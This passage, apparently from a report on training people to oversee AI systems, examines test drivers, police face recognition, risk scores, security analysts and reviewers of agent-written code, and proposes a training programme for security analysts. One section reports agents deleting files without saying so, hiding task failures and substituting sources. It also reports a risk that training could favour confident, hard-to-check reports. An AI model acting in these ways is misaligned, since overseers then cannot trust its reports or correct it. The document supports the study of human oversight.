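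After the crash, Uber restored the second person, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems available. The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require safety reports from companies and check that their plans included adequate monitoring of drivers. In November 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. A company can build a thorough programme from the guidance, but no rule requires it to, so as a national standard the guidance fails the first of the five tests. It also cannot guarantee that every driver repeats the training or takes a test she can fail. Some states have their own requirements for testing automated vehicles.

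Remote operators have even less time in an emergency. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres a second, so with a half-second delay in the video link, it travels ten metres before the operator can see a new hazard. It makes more sense to train operators to help a vehicle that has already stopped than to rely on them to brake. This job does not appear to have a common examination either.

### Police and face recognition

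A police officer can upload a photo of a suspect to a service that searches billions of photos for similar faces. In a collection that large, a stranger may closely resemble the suspect, and the service may return that stranger as a match even if it has no photo of the suspect. The officer then has to notice that the two are different people.

*Facial Recognition Services* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined seven federal law enforcement agencies. All seven had started using facial recognition services without requiring training. Usable records from six of them showed about 60,000 searches made while they required no training. By April 2023, only two agencies required it. The FBI had told its own privacy and ethics reviewers that certain staff had to take a course, but it only recommended one. Of the 196 FBI staff who had used one service, ten had completed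 face-recognition training.

The agencies have since carried out all the audit's recommendations on training. In December 2023 the FBI made training compulsory for staff who use these services. In June 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement introduced a process to limit accounts on Clearview AI, a commercial service, to trained investigators and review the list of account holders every year. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and told staff to stop using them. It also created a compulsory online course for anyone who plans to use face recognition. The course covers how to compare facial features and why this is difficult. Three of the audit's ten recommendations, all about privacy, remain open.

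These agencies now pass the first test, and the border agency's course at least partly passes the second, because officers check the software's answer by comparing faces themselves. But GAO doesn't report that staff practise on false matches, take an exam they can fail or repeat the course. The yearly review of accounts checks who has been trained but doesn't retrain them. The audit covered only federal agencies, so it doesn't show what city police departments do.

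Adding a test would be fairly simple. An agency could give officers 20 searches, half of them in a collection that does not contain the suspect, and count how often they accept a lookalike and how often they reject the right person.

### Officials and risk scores

A benefits official may see a score that estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. About three in ten claimants with a score of 70% should turn out to be honest, so one honest claimant doesn't show that the score was wrong. This makes it hard to judge trainees' answers by outcomes. The official can still catch a score based on bad information, such as a salary the software counted twice, so an instructor could plant errors like this in the facts behind the score.

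The time available to check each case depends on the caseload. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The researchers ran the workshops to design better interfaces and did not report whether one approach caught more errors than another.

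An official who checked only borderline scores would miss some serious mistakes, because counting a salary twice could push a score far beyond the borderline. She would also need to check a few scores far from the borderline, chosen at random.

The American, Canadian and European rules in the previous section require, or will require, some training for officials like her. Without practice on wrong scores or a pass mark, that training fails the third and fourth tests.

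### Security analysts

Security software looks for signs of intrusion, such as a login from an unusual place, and can produce more alerts than staff have time to investigate. AI sorts the alerts, and an analyst decides what to do about them. The AI can mark a real attack as harmless, and the analyst has to check alerts it has dismissed to find the mistake. She also has to notice when it mistakes harmless activity for an attack, because the response may cut off a computer that people need.

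Shilpi Handa of the market research firm IDC argues in Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills* that security platforms are starting to act on their own and notify people afterwards. An analyst can then reverse a wrong action but not prevent it. Handa adds that buyers often rely on the vendor's accuracy figures without having them independently checked, and that security teams commonly admit to overriding the AI. She gives no numbers, and the overrides could reflect either good judgement or general distrust. A team can tell which only if it records whether each override was right.

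Most of the guidance for this work is informal. IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* collects advice from technology professionals, such as asking the AI for its second most likely explanation and considering how much damage a mistake could do. These habits are sensible, but no standard course appears to require analysts to learn them or to check whether they have. The job as a whole therefore fails all five tests, although a good employer could pass the last four on its own.

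### Engineers and a growing pile of code

An AI agent can write a change to a program and propose it in a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change is added. The reviewer has to catch code that runs but does the wrong thing.

Organisations disagree about whether people should review code written by AI agents at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines from OWASP (a software security organisation) and Debian (which develops a free operating system) require a person to review every change. The company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code. Even where review is required, engineers have no common course or examination in supervising agents. This job fails all five tests too.

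*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

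The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

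The study's evidence on output is stronger than its evidence on review. For output, the researchers compared each developer's work before and after the developer started using AI, and allowed for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The review figures only describe how one company changed during a period when it also changed its main coding tool and three new AI models came out, so they cannot show how much of the decline AI caused.

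They also do not show that the software got worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work did not rise. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the new problems may take longer to appear, such as security holes and code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would miss such problems.

Other organisations show the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and wrote fewer comments per line on both kinds over time. The analysis could identify AI-written code only if the AI had left traces, so some of the code classed as human-written probably came from AI.

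In a survey by Newman and colleagues at a large software company, 71% of respondents said their code reviews had moved towards bigger questions, such as design and intent. Half said that reviewing had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. Reviewers may therefore be making harder judgements while learning less from the work. Those who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty keeping up. These are opinions, and only 9% of the people invited took part, but the survey drew 2,590 responses.

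### Attention when the workload is light

Mitchell and colleagues argue that constant approvals wear people down, or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that this could also change the agent, because developers may use people's approvals to train later versions. If tired reviewers approve whatever reports look confident and are easy to skim, training will favour such reports, which are even harder to check properly. They present this as a risk and report no experiment showing that it has happened.

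Supervising AI may wear people down even when the workload is small. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who supervised an AI assistant for 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found this manageable, but they still described the work as boring, tedious and "like a chore".

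The tutors did not know whether their comments changed anything, and the lecturer used the comments only once to adjust the assistant. The tutors also had no agreed standard, and one realised that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Practice alone did not fix this, as only one tutor reported a growing sense of mastery between the fifth and ninth weeks.

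In the ninth week the researchers adjusted the assistant and added features to the tutors' screens, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones. Afterwards, all but one tutor reported more mastery, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it cannot show that the new features caused the improvement. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. It does show that supervision can quickly become tedious, even for people who chose to teach and have only a few conversations to read. Planting errors and giving tutors immediate feedback might help.

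### Why pilot training does not transfer directly

A pilot knows where the aircraft should be going, but an engineer who asks an agent to make a website easier to use may not know what the right result looks like. The tutors had the same difficulty. But even open-ended work usually has some definite requirements. In the programming experiment in the first section, for example, a charge and an equal refund had to leave a balance of zero. Supervisors can practise writing down such requirements before they look at the agent's work, then checking the work against them. Training can't help much with the less definite parts of the work until the organisation decides what it wants.

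AI software also changes more often than most training schedules allow for. At the company that He and colleagues studied, three new models became available between September 2025 and February 2026. An engineer who trained in August and again in March would have had no training between those releases. Training at fixed intervals is therefore not enough, so an employer can also retrain people whenever the software changes substantially. Nobody knows how much practice with one model's mistakes helps with the next one's.

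Another obstacle is that no agreed list of failures exists. Mitchell and colleagues say a complete list is impossible because developers design agents to handle tasks nobody has specified in advance. But an incomplete list can still be useful. The FAA accepts that pilots cannot practise every malfunction, and Mitchell and colleagues describe several failures that an instructor could use. Agents have deleted files without reporting it, called tools that don't exist, replaced a source they could not open with another, and hidden task failures.

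Sharing such cases is harder than listing them. IEEE Spectrum reported that Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing self-driving cars there. If companies don't share their failures, each has to discover the same problems separately.

Finally, no body licenses people to supervise AI. An employer can still make access to the software depend on training, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement did with its face-recognition accounts. It could, for example, let engineers who had not passed a test use an agent but not approve its changes. Such a test would not be independent, because the employer writes it and also wants the work done. Nobody outside can tell whether its pass mark means the same as a competitor's. The lack of a licensing body is a serious obstacle to a standard programme, but it is not a good reason for an employer to have no programme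 at all.

### A programme for the security analyst

Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI to sort its security alerts. The software closes the ones it classifies as harmless, passes on the rest, and sometimes recommends cutting a computer off from the network. The numbers in this example are invented.

The group would first work out how the software fails and how quickly an analyst must react. If an intruder could reach patients' records 30 minutes after a suspicious login, one objective might be to reopen a wrongly closed login alert within ten minutes, which leaves 20 to block the intruder. Another might be to find out what a computer does before approving a recommendation to disconnect it.

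Analysts would then practise with at least four kinds of failure:

- The software closes an alert about a real intrusion.
- It raises no alert, although the records show an intrusion.
- It recommends cutting off a computer that is only running a backup.
- Its summary mentions a record that it never opened.

The Berlin experiments suggest that each kind needs its own exercises. Most cases in a session should be ones the software gets right, or analysts will learn to reject everything. The instructor should explain each mistake soon afterwards.

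Drills would start with one alert and no deadline. The instructor would gradually add more alerts, phone calls from worried colleagues and a time limit, and would vary when and how the failure appeared. The instructor would also choose one check that analysts must make however rushed they are, such as whether a computer is keeping a patient's monitor running.

Once a month, each analyst would spend an hour sorting recorded alerts without the AI. With recordings, nobody has to switch off the software that protects the live network. New analysts would sort recorded alerts without the AI for several weeks before they started working with it, partly because of the earlier experiment with programmers who learned a new library.

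For the test, the group might mix 40 wrong decisions with 360 correct ones. To pass, an analyst would have to catch at least 32 of the wrong ones and reject no more than 36 of the correct ones. The examiner would pause the test a few times to ask the analyst what a record showed. Anyone who failed would need more training before approving the software's recommendations. Forty errors give only a rough measure of how well an analyst catches them, as the earlier sample-size example showed. Errors are also much more common in the test than at work, so the group should plant a few in ordinary shifts as well.

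Analysts would repeat the test every six months and after any major update. Before an update, the group would run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recorded alerts. If the versions disagreed on 50, experienced staff would investigate those and turn the new version's mistakes into exercises. They would also check some alerts on which the versions agreed, because both could be wrong. Analysts would do the exercises and pass a short test before supervising the new version.

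The evidence for these elements varies a good deal, and nobody has tested them together.

| Element | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Objectives based on the job | Long use in nuclear power, but no trial of its effect on safety |
| Practice with failures | Laboratory experiments, mostly with students |
| Timed drills | Studies of pressure training in sport, law enforcement and other work, but not in security |
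| Practice without the AI | Evidence that some of pilots' skills fade, but none that an hour a month is enough |
| Pass standard | Sound methods for measuring both kinds of mistake, but the pass marks are a judgement |
| Retraining after updates | Reasoning only |

### Changing the system instead

A critic could object that training addresses the wrong part of the problem. In the Tempe crash, the driver's knowledge of the system was not at fault, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. A second person in the car or working emergency braking would have helped on every trip, whether or not the driver remembered her training.

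Gaube and colleagues warn that people may be unable to carry out some kinds of oversight, and that poor arrangements can make them responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Training people for such a role could make matters worse, because the employer could use their certificates to claim that somebody was in control.

The evidence from software supports the same conclusion. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues thought it most helpful when organisations gave reviewers better conditions and made authors check their code more before submitting it. Mitchell and colleagues propose training, but they also want employers to limit what agents may do without approval and to drop targets that reward output over scrutiny. The company in the study of 802 developers had set a target of this kind.

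Changing the system has drawbacks too. If the hospital group required a person to approve every disconnection, an intruder would have more time to spread while the software waited for approval. Bainbridge pointed out that redesign can also leave people with whatever the designers could not automate. The tutors' continuing doubts about their usefulness suggest that a better screen solves only part of the problem.

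Redesign should still come first if a supervisor has only seconds to act or far more output than she can read, because training can't give her more time. Training makes sense for the decisions she still has to make after the redesign, and its results can show when the system needs further limits. If trained analysts still missed half of the wrongly closed login alerts, the hospital group should stop letting the software close login alerts.
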